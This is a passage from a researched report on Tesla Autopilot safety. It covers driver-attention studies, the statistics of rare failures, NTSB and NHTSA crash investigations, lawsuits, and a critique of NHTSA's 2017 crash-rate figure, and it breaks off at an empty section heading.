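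One of the drivers commented in the Slashdot discussion. They had joined the study after seeing a flyer at a Tesla service centre, had driven with the cameras since September 2016 and remembered them perhaps 1% of the time. They had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, and they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. This supports Fridman's explanation that drivers learn the system's limits, but people who volunteer for such a study may be more attentive than most drivers.

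### What the face cameras showed

MIT's later work casts doubt on the suspicion that drivers were performing for the cameras. Owners in those studies were also filmed, and they still looked at their touchscreens and let go of the wheel.

*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the moments when owners chose to switch Autopilot off. The follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, statistically models drivers' glances around 290 such moments on motorways, none of them emergencies. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than after the driver took over. The longest and most frequent were unrelated to driving and went down towards the lap or across to the centre stack. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 63 metres.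 Drivers made fewer driving-related glances off the road, such as mirror checks. Their glances at the road were about as long as in manual driving, so they did not make up for looking away by watching the road for longer in between.

This comparison is limited because it sets Autopilot against only the first few seconds of manual driving. Drivers who have just taken over are often about to leave the motorway or change lanes, and would watch the road closely in any car. Some of the difference may therefore come from these manoeuvres.

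MIT's other 2021 paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, is less open to this objection because it also covers the moment when drivers switched Autopilot on. It followed 16 owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, glances down and to the centre stack rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. The road was presumably much the same a few seconds earlier. But Autopilot may not have caused every extra glance, because a driver may switch it on in order to choose music.

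These drivers began to behave differently as soon as the car was steering, and continued to do so until they were about to take over. Their attention did not fade gradually over a long, boring period of monitoring.

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, lent a Model S to ten commuters for a week and asked them to use Autopilot on a busy motorway as much as they felt comfortable doing. The set-up so closely resembles that of Salehi and colleagues' Iowa study that the drivers may be the same people. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the greatest total time they spent looking away during a series of closely spaced glances off the road. Gaspar and Carney concluded that drivers might be more willing to take unusually long "outlier"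 looks when the car is steering. These looks can have little effect on the average, so a driver who mostly glances away for one second but looks down for eight seconds once an hour still has a short average glance.

*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) reports on 16 devoted owners who were filmed for three days each and had Autopilot on every day. Their off-road glances were somewhat similar to those of manual drivers tuning a radio, though much more variable. Car makers have long used radio tuning as a yardstick for the most distraction that a task in the car should cause, but it takes only seconds, while an owner may use Autopilot for an hour. The result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and it fits quite well with what MIT found later.

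### Why both results can be true

Morando's team and Fridman's team measured different things, so the same driver could produce both results on one trip. If a driver looked at a touchscreen for three seconds on an empty road, then looked up, saw cones half a mile ahead and took over in good time, Morando's team would record a long off-road glance and Fridman's would record an anticipated tricky situation.

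The long glances may matter more than that explanation suggests, because Fridman's method could miss problems that drivers didn't notice. The team looked for tricky situations in clips of disengagements, and most disengagements happen because a driver decides to take over. A driver who never noticed a problem would not have taken over, so there would have been no clip to review unless the system itself disengaged.

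The method would have picked up a driver who took over too late, so the absence of late responses is informative, but it cannot count the occasions when a driver should have responded and did nothing. Suppose a driver meets ten narrowed lanes in a month, sees nine of them coming and takes the wheel each time. At the tenth, the driver is reading a message, and Autopilot wobbles through with a foot to spare. The researchers would find nine tricky situations and nine good responses, and report a perfect record. They would report the same record if there had been another 20 wobbles.

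Disengagements are also a poor sample of the difficulties on a road. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, sorted 525 takeovers from Autopilot by eight men in the MIT project according to how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In 324 of them (62%), the car was travelling at about 63 mph and barely changed speed or direction. In roughly four cases out of ten, the car left the motorway or joined a smaller road within a minute. Drivers who plan to take the next exit have a reason to look up, whatever they were doing a mile earlier.

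The 16 owners in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* behaved this way. Their extra glances and hands-free driving lasted until they approached a disengagement, so clips from around that moment may show drivers near their most attentive. The glance model's 290 clips all came from around disengagements, so drivers' glances in the middle of a long drive could have been worse than the model suggests.

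One way to avoid this problem is to study handovers that the car starts, because the driver does not choose when they happen. MIT researchers did this with 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. The cars issued 265 takeover requests in 5,514 miles, about one every 21 miles. In the ten seconds before a request, the drivers had their hands off the wheel 78% of the time, as Super Cruise allows, and about 80% of their glances were at the road.

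When the request came, many drivers looked away from the road. The share of glances to the road fell to 69%, while the share to the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had happened. About six seconds passed before they began to look at the road more again. Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 70 mph, a car travels 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise kept steering until the driver took over, so the delay was less dangerous than it would be in a car that stopped steering immediately. These figures don't cover hazards that the car fails to detect, because it then makes no request.

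### How many uneventful miles are enough

Rare failures would have been hard to find in 112,500 miles, even with a perfect method. Under the statistical rule of three, *n* independent attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. This is because if each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

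With no late responses in 8,729 tricky situations, the upper limit on their rate is 3 in 8,729, or about one in 2,900. Rei's lower count gives almost the same limit.

Even a low failure rate can produce many late responses, because drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot would meet about 780 of them. If drivers responded late to one in 2,900 tricky situations, this driver would do so about once every four years, and a hundred thousand such drivers would do so about 27,000 times a year. The true rate may be far lower, and most late responses would do no harm. But the study cannot rule this rate out, and a researcher who followed a couple of dozen cars for a year or two could easily have seen nothing wrong.

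| To show that drivers respond late less often than | Tricky situations needed, with no failures | Autopilot miles needed, at one every 12.9 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 | 39,000 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 | 387,000 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 39 million |

Fridman's team had enough miles for the top row of this table but less than a third of the miles needed for the next row. Deaths are rarer still, at roughly one per 100 million miles on American roads, so researchers would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that a system had a lower rate.

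The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, which makes the study's evidence look stronger than it is. Its thousands of tricky situations came from a small group of people, and a careful driver who handles one well will probably handle the next 300 well too. Public safety depends partly on how many drivers are careless. MIT had put its equipment in 23 Teslas. If each had one driver and none of the 23 was careless, the same reasoning would only show that fewer than about one in eight of the owners who might volunteer are careless, and it would show nothing about owners who would never agree to a camera.

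The MIT result is still good evidence that keen, experienced owners of early Teslas had usually anticipated the problem when they took over, but Musk used it to support claims that went well beyond that.

### Whether other makes show the same pattern

NHTSA paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018). Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent ten cars, two each from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. Unlike MIT's group of Tesla owners, the drivers were evenly split between men and women and between two age bands, from 25 to 54. They drove 70,384 miles with the car controlling both steering and speed.

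Drivers were no more distracted with the automation on than with it off. In 15-second clips, they were doing something besides driving 66% of the time with no assistance active and 60% of the time with steering and speed both automated. These activities were mostly harmless, since the most common was talking to a passenger. While drivers were doing something else, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

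Virginia Tech might have missed what MIT found for several reasons. Its coders counted a look at a mirror as a look at the road, while MIT counted it as an off-road glance that helps with driving. Its drivers were new to their cars and had just been trained in them, whereas MIT's Tesla owners had chosen and bought theirs. Only 24 of the 120 drivers drove a Tesla, and the main results combine all five makes. The study also measured the average share of time with eyes off the road, which a few very long glances by a few drivers would barely change. Among drivers who were not doing any other task, the study did find eight glances of more than two seconds at the instrument panel with both functions on, compared with one when neither was on, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

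The drivers also responded well to warnings to hold the wheel. The researchers reviewed 449 of these warnings, and in 118 cases the driver had no hands on the wheel. Those who reacted took 0.94 seconds on average, but in 23 cases the driver did not react within five seconds. In the examples of slow or missing responses that the researchers examined closely, drivers were deliberately testing how long they could go without holding the wheel, often while explaining it to a passenger. The researchers called this potentially beneficial, because the drivers were watching the road in light traffic and learning the system's limits. The drivers were still experimenting on a public road, much as they would be with the trial and error that owners recommended to Dikmen and Burns.

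By contrast, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month with the system as at the start. Once used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Volvo was also one of the five makes in the Virginia Tech study, where the link between automation and other activities did not change significantly from week to week. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but combining five makes may have hidden a change in one of them, or the teams may have counted different things as inattention.

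The Volvo result is easier to reconcile with the immediate change among MIT's Tesla owners. MIT studied behavior within a single drive among drivers already used to Autopilot, while IIHS studied behavior over the first month. A new owner might become bolder from week to week and, by the end of the month, relax as soon as the system comes on.

*Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) examined dangerous moments in a year of recordings from 50 people who drove their own cars with partial automation. It found 235 crashes, near-crashes and similar events, 47 of them while the automation was in use. In 57% of those 47, the driver was misusing the system, for example by doing something else, driving with no hands on the wheel or using it away from a motorway. In 13%, or about six cases, the system neither reacted to the danger nor warned the driver.

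This approach can catch failures that a study of takeovers would miss. But the 57% means little unless we know how often the same people misused the automation when nothing went wrong. If they also had their hands off the wheel or their minds on something else for 57% of all their automated miles, misuse would not have made a dangerous moment any more likely. Similarly, the 47 events are a fifth of the total, which would be bad if drivers used the automation for a tenth of their miles and good if they used it for half.

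Like Tesla drivers, Volvo drivers let go of the wheel and paid less attention, and Yang and colleagues found broadly similar kinds of takeover with Autopilot and Super Cruise. None of these studies had enough comparable drivers of each make to show whether Tesla drivers look away more than others.

### When looking away is dangerous

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* led to headlines about Tesla drivers becoming inattentive. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) criticized those headlines and quoted the paper's caution that looking off the road does not automatically imply distraction. The paper also warns that nobody knows how much attention a driver needs with automation on to be as safe as in a conventional car. Both points are correct. The MIT researchers still thought Tesla might need a better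 way to manage drivers' attention, which CleanTechnica also quoted.

In the MIT recordings, the glances that increased most were to the lap and the centre stack, and these are not part of supervising the car. Glances that are part of it, such as checks of the mirrors or the Autosteer icon, became rarer.

Shutko and colleagues found that the owners in their study either mostly held the wheel or mostly did not, and that this had no relation to where they looked. A driver may therefore be watching the traffic closely with folded arms, or reading with a hand on the wheel.

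How long a driver looks away at a time can matter more than the total time spent looking away. For example, a car on Autopilot at 70 mph might not react to a stationary lorry that comes into view six seconds ahead. Braking hard, at 0.7 g, the driver needs 71 metres to stop, so they must start braking within 3.7 seconds of the lorry coming into view. If they take 1.5 seconds to understand the scene and press the pedal, they have 2.2 seconds to look up.

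Suppose two drivers each spend one minute of an hour looking at the touchscreen. The first takes 40 glances of 1.5 seconds and always looks up in time, whenever the lorry appears. The second takes 12 glances of five seconds, and looks up too late if the lorry appears in the first 2.8 seconds of any of them. The second driver is therefore in danger for about 34 seconds of the hour, while the first is never in danger. A researcher who measured only the total time spent looking away from the road would score them the same.

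Few people would look down for five seconds while steering by hand at 70 mph. On most roads Autosteer makes such a glance safer, but it does nothing about a stationary lorry that the car has failed to recognise. Autosteer makes drivers comfortable taking the long glances that Gaspar and Carney recorded, and these leave them the least time to deal with an obstacle the car has missed.

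## What crash investigators found

A Tesla records its speed, braking and steering, including any force the driver puts on the wheel. After a crash, investigators can use these data to work out what the car and driver did second by second, although they usually have to infer where the driver was looking. Their first major Autopilot case was a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, in which a Model S drove into the side of a lorry and the car's driver died. US regulators have since examined hundreds of other crashes. In many of them, the car did not respond to something in its path, and the driver had time to react but did so too late or not at all.

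### The crash near Williston

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) is the fullest account of the crash. The driver, a 40-year-old man, was traveling from a job in Cedar Key, Florida, to another in North Carolina. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

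The car displayed seven messages to hold the wheel. After six of them it sounded a chime, but it never sounded the second, louder chime. The driver was evidently awake when the warnings came, and a brief touch on the wheel was enough to keep Autopilot on.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.2 minutes before impact | The driver switches Autosteer back on after almost stopping |
| 1 minute 51 seconds before | He raises the set speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and does nothing more that the car records |
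| 1 minute 35 seconds before | From this point on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds before | The car comes over a crest and the two drivers can see each other |
| Impact | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph |
| 8.4 seconds after | The car hits a utility pole and its airbags inflate |

The lorry had been coming the other way and was turning left across the car's path into a side road. The Florida Highway Patrol cited its driver for failing to give way. A motorist behind the lorry saw the Tesla for several seconds and thought it would have to slow down. Instead, the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof.

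NHTSA estimated that the lorry was visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g needs about 130 metres to stop, which the car would cover in just under four seconds at its original speed. This driver could therefore have looked elsewhere for three of the seven seconds and still stopped. He may have had less time, because the lorry could have been waiting to turn when it first came into view, and drivers don't normally brake for a waiting lorry. But he did not brake even at the last moment, when about 45 feet of the lorry had crossed in front of him.

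The car did not brake either. Its automatic emergency braking worked only if the camera and radar both detected the same hazard. The camera recognised vehicles mainly from behind, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, so neither was well suited to detecting a trailer crossing the road.

Other cars of the time had the same weakness. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency also asked a dozen manufacturers about their cars up to the 2016 model year, and none reported a braking system designed for crossing traffic. Automatic braking would probably have failed in almost any car on that road, but in most cars the driver would have been steering.

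The NTSB found no evidence that the driver was using a phone or computer at the time, though damage to his phone and one of his laptops made the examination inconclusive. It concluded that he had not been paying attention, but it could not determine why.

### Two official readings of the same crash

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Eight months later, the NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause. The two agencies agreed that Tesla had not designed the car to detect a crossing lorry, but disagreed about whether Tesla had done enough about drivers who stop watching the road.

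NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who confused the modes, used Autopilot on unsuitable roads, stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. They had tested safeguards and built them into the product, and NHTSA judged that the safeguards dealt with any unreasonable risk.

Car makers in the United States cannot simply blame owners for misuse. NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court decision involving General Motors, under which reasonably foreseeable ordinary abuse may amount to a safety defect. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It also wrote that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers, because people do not always read the manual. NHTSA therefore accepted that Tesla had a duty to guard against misuse, but thought Tesla had met it.

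This conclusion relied partly on the lockout, which Tesla introduced four months after the crash. NHTSA also had little reason at the time to think that long inattention was a common cause of Autopilot crashes, because in most of the other crashes it reviewed, drivers had less than three seconds to notice the danger and respond. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

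The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. At one point, the car went nearly six minutes between warnings without detecting his hands on the wheel. The NTSB also argued that steering-wheel force is a poor measure of attention because driving is mainly a visual task, and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

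The NTSB wrote that it could not determine why the driver was inattentive, but it also attributed his inattention to overreliance on Autopilot, based on how he had used it throughout the trip. That pattern suggests he trusted Autopilot too much, but it cannot show what he was doing in the last ten seconds before the crash, or that he would have been watching the road in an ordinary car. He had committed eight speeding offences in about five years, so he may have been a risk-taker whatever he drove.

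The NTSB's criticism about roads is also less straightforward, because Tesla described suitable roads in different ways. The crash happened on US-27A, which has two lanes in each direction, a central median and ordinary side turnings. The manual's stricter wording, about roads with entry and exit ramps, excluded US-27A. But Tesla had told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A had a divider. Tesla's software treated it as a preferred road and would have allowed 90 mph. The driver had more clearly broken the rules earlier in the trip, when he used Autopilot on a two-lane road with no divider.

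The two agencies' different jobs explain part of the disagreement. NHTSA enforces vehicle-safety law and has to decide whether a design creates an unreasonable risk. The NTSB looks for anything that might prevent the next crash, but it cannot order a recall and does not assign blame. In this case, it recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using systems like Autopilot outside the conditions they were designed for. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt attributed the crash to "the combined effects of human error and the lack of sufficient system safeguards".

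### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

The NTSB later investigated three more Autopilot crashes, which involved different roads and hazards. Comparing them with the Williston crash helps show which of its features mattered most.

On 22 January 2018, a Model S in the carpool lane of a motorway in Culver City, California, hit a stationary fire engine. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla had been following a large vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle moved into the next lane, three to four seconds before the crash. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. It warned the driver of a collision 0.49 seconds before impact and hit the fire engine at 31 mph without braking.

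The driver told investigators that he had been having coffee and a bagel and never saw the fire engine. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. The fire engine was roughly 35 to 45 metres away when the vehicle in front moved aside, and an alert driver going 21 mph could have stopped in about 20 metres.

Tesla had designed Autopilot for this kind of road, so restricting it to suitable roads would not have prevented the crash. The driver told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself, so the name had not misled him. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds, but it gave no warning in that time because the system waited ten minutes at speeds between 8 and 25 mph. Tesla had presumably judged that inattention was less dangerous in slow traffic, but here the car accelerated out of the slow traffic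 while the driver was still not watching.

The Culver City driver said he usually rested a hand lightly on the bottom of the wheel. The car could miss a light touch, so if his account is true, he was touching the wheel for longer than the 78 seconds the car detected in 29 minutes.

On 23 March 2018, a Model X using Autopilot was approaching a left exit on a motorway in Mountain View, California. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered the car left into the paved area between the exit lane and the main lanes, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. His injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the cushioning device on the end of the barrier after an earlier crash wrecked it.

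The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him, but he had held the wheel much more than the drivers in Williston and Culver City. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) reports that Autopilot had been on continuously for 18 minutes 55 seconds, with two visual alerts and one audible one. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, reviewed the case in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which says his hands were off the wheel for about a third of that time. The car therefore detected his hands for most of that time, yet he did nothing as it left its lane. This is the clearest support for the NTSB's argument that steering-wheel force is a poor measure of attention.

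The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one near Williston. A lorry pulled out of a private driveway and across a main road without stopping at the stop sign, and a Model 3 went under its trailer at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. But this driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Claims Journal, 2019). The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds before impact.

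| | Williston | Culver City | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Main road with side turnings | Motorway | Motorway | Main road with driveways |
| What the car hit | Crossing lorry | Stationary fire engine | End of a barrier | Crossing lorry |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 31 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes in all | 29 minutes in all | Last 19 minutes | Last 10 seconds |
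| Hands detected | 25 seconds | 78 seconds | About two-thirds of the time | Not in the last 8 seconds |

The Delray Beach crash happened ten seconds after the driver switched Autopilot on, too soon for boredom from a long stretch of monitoring to explain it. It fits better with MIT's finding that owners began to look away more as soon as the car was steering. A quicker warning to hold the wheel would hardly have helped, since even the 15-second limit that European regulators were introducing for lane-keeping systems is longer than the time Autopilot was on. Preventing Autopilot from working on that road could have helped, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* criticises Tesla for not doing so. It also names NHTSA as a contributor, for failing to develop a way to check that manufacturers had put such limits in place.

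When the NTSB published its report on the Culver City crash in August 2019, Tesla was the only manufacturer that had not replied to the agency's request, made after the Williston crash, to improve driver monitoring.

### Driver error, designer error and distraction

Human-factors researchers objected that some explanations for these crashes, such as "driver error" and "distraction", describe what a driver did without explaining why it seemed reasonable at the time.

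Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, apply this criticism to Williston. They use the perceptual cycle model, developed by the psychologist Ulric Neisser in 1976, in which people approach a situation with a mental template formed by past experience. The template guides what they look for and what they do, and what they then perceive confirms or changes the template.

A driver with the right template for Autopilot would have noticed the lorry, checked whether the car was responding, and taken over when it was not. The researchers think the Williston driver had a different template. He had driven the car for about nine months and had posted videos of himself testing what Autopilot could do. It had nearly always worked, so he may have come to expect that it would. If he was not looking for hazards, he was unlikely to notice one that Autopilot could not handle.

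They call the underlying cause "designer error". The term comes from the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who studied Second World War bomber pilots who retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. On this view, Tesla was wrong to rely on people to keep watching a machine that seldom fails.

Banks and colleagues acknowledge that their account is subjective and that nobody can validate it, because they inferred the driver's thoughts from official reports. They also overstate their disagreement with NHTSA by saying it concluded that human error was the primary cause. NHTSA inferred that the driver was distracted for a long time and found no defect, but it did not rank the causes of the crash. The term "designer error" also has a weakness, since neither the car's driver nor its designers caused the lorry to turn across the road.

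Their explanation is still more useful than the label "driver error" because it leads to testable predictions. If experience produces the wrong template, drivers should become less careful as they get used to the system, whereas a driver who was careless by nature would be equally careless from the first day. IIHS's month-long study of Volvo drivers and the later interviews with Tesla owners both support the first prediction.

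CIEHF makes a similar criticism of the Mountain View report, arguing that "distraction" is the wrong word for a man playing a game while the car drove. A distracted driver is engaged in driving and briefly turns to something else, but this driver had apparently stopped treating driving as his main task.

The distinction affects what regulators might do. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices, for example, recommend tasks that a driver can complete in glances of two seconds or less, with no more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. Such limits help drivers who keep looking back at the road, but do little for those who believe the car is monitoring it for them.

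CIEHF also disputes the NTSB's conclusion that the driver's familiarity with the car played no part. He knew how to operate Autopilot, but that is different from knowing where it would fail, and experience of its successes may have made him trust it too much. The objection is fair, but the NTSB did list overreliance alongside distraction in its probable cause, so the two bodies disagree less than CIEHF's criticism suggests.

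### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

Four crashes are too few to show whether the same failures occurred more widely. NHTSA looked for a pattern across many more crashes in its investigation EA22-002, which grew out of an inquiry into Teslas that hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The closing analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

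| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently overrode Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
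| Total | 956 | 29 |

The total is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA excluded the last three groups, which make up almost 40% of the cases and about half of the fatal ones. The strongest evidence concerns the 211 frontal crashes, in which 14 people died.

For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases (54%), and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight cases. In 2017, NHTSA had thought that long inattention was unusual in Autopilot crashes, but the larger set of files showed that the Williston crash was fairly typical of this group.

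Investigators also had records of what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. That share is high partly because drivers who brake in good time usually avoid the crash and never enter the files. Many drivers in ordinary rear-end crashes also brake late. The visibility figures are more informative because they show that many of these crashes were avoidable.

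NHTSA found that drivers had crashed even while meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so it is hard to blame the crashes entirely on people who ignored warnings. Some drivers had apparently met those requirements without watching the road.

One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. The car and its driver failed in much the same way as in the Williston crash seven years earlier, despite newer hardware and many software updates.

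In 2017, NHTSA described crashes involving mode confusion as isolated events with no pattern that suggested a defect. But six years of later files contained 111 crashes in which the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on, as one driver in the Warwickshire study did at a motorway exit. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer.

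NHTSA thought Tesla's design made this more likely. Autosteer resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switched itself off. The other companies' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system available in so many situations. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting the driver was not in control.

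In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that this gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In 2017 the agency had also considered misuse foreseeable but had thought Tesla's safeguards were sufficient. By 2024 it had decided that they were not, and Tesla had recalled all its Autopilot-equipped cars in the United States in December 2023.

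These findings don't give a crash rate. That would require a complete count of Autopilot crashes and the number of miles driven on Autopilot, preferably for each type of road. NHTSA did not have a complete count because Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device fires. Airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Even some severe crashes go unreported, for example when the impact breaks the car's antenna or there is no mobile signal.

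The number of reports is also hard to compare across manufacturers, because most of Tesla's competitors rely on customers to tell them about crashes and may miss many that Tesla would detect. NHTSA said it had therefore also considered the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible. Investigators can learn from those circumstances how Autopilot and its drivers fail together, but not how often this happens or how many crashes Autopilot prevents, since prevented crashes are not reported.

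After closing EA22-002, NHTSA opened another inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It closed its inquiry into Summon on 3 April 2026, according to Tparts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*. On 18 March, it had also closed a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility, which listed nine crashes (NHTSA, 2026). The agency can close a preliminary evaluation to begin a deeper investigation, as it did with EA22-002, so this closure does not necessarily mean it was satisfied.

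### Tesla's defence and the lawsuits

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. After the NTSB's findings on Culver City, the company told Fortune (2019) that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and stops working for those who ignore its warnings. It also said that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance, but a single crash cannot test a claim about crash rates.

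The defence has some merit, and the owners interviewed in 2022 readily accepted that they were responsible. But the reminders were of limited use in the crashes the NTSB investigated. The Williston driver responded to them but still did not watch the road. In Culver City the next reminder was not due for more than six minutes, and in Delray Beach there was no time for one. Tesla conceded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

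Lawsuits over deaths have tested the same argument, though few have reached a jury. The Williston driver's family had taken no legal action by June 2017, when Fortune (2017) reported on the NTSB's evidence. Tesla has settled some later cases.

One case Tesla did not settle was over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and killed Naibel Benavides, a bystander. She had never agreed to supervise the car or seen any of its warnings. In August 2025 a jury put most of the blame on the driver but held Tesla partly responsible. The damages against the company were $243 million, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. Tesla said it would appeal.

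In September 2026, Carscoops reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose 2014 Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 mph in February 2023. His brother, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. According to the lawsuit, Tesla's advertising had led Mendoza Martinez to believe the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car.

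Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the plaintiffs could sue over some of Musk's statements, including one that a car on Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. The rulings let the claims proceed but did not decide whether the advertising had caused the crash. To decide that, a jury would have had to consider what Mendoza Martinez had seen and believed, which the car's data could not show. The case was settled on confidential terms, so no jury will decide the question.

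## Whether Autopilot lowered crash rates

NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate from its review of 956 crashes, but it had published one in January 2017, in the report that closed its investigation of the Williston crash. NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag inflated and found that Teslas had almost 40% fewer of them per mile after receiving Autosteer. Musk quoted the finding on Twitter the same day, and news outlets ran headlines that presented it as a vindication of Autopilot. Two years later a data-analysis company obtained the figures and found that NHTSA had left out some of the mileage for more than half of the cars.

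### How NHTSA arrived at 40%

NHTSA used Tesla's data on 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016. It added up the miles and airbag crashes before and after the cars received Autosteer, then divided crashes by miles for each period. It published only the rates. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) provides the totals.

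| | Airbag crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64,788,137 | 1.33 |
| After Autosteer | 192 | 235,880,377 | 0.81 |

The second rate is 39% lower than the first, so NHTSA's division was correct.

Even with perfect mileage records, this comparison would not have measured Autopilot's effect. The "after" row covers every mile the cars drove once they had Autosteer, whether or not it was on, as NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote. The owners in Fridman's MIT study used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. If the owners in NHTSA's data were similar and crashes were spread evenly over their miles, preventing every crash while Autosteer was on would have lowered the overall rate by only about 35%. Under those assumptions, Autosteer alone could not explain the 39% fall.

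Automatic emergency braking may explain some of the drop in crash rates. Tesla switched on emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so cars had these features for all of the miles driven after the release but only some of the miles driven before it. NHTSA could have checked for this by looking at Teslas of the same age whose owners never bought the Autopilot package, but it asked Tesla only about cars with the package.

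### The missing miles

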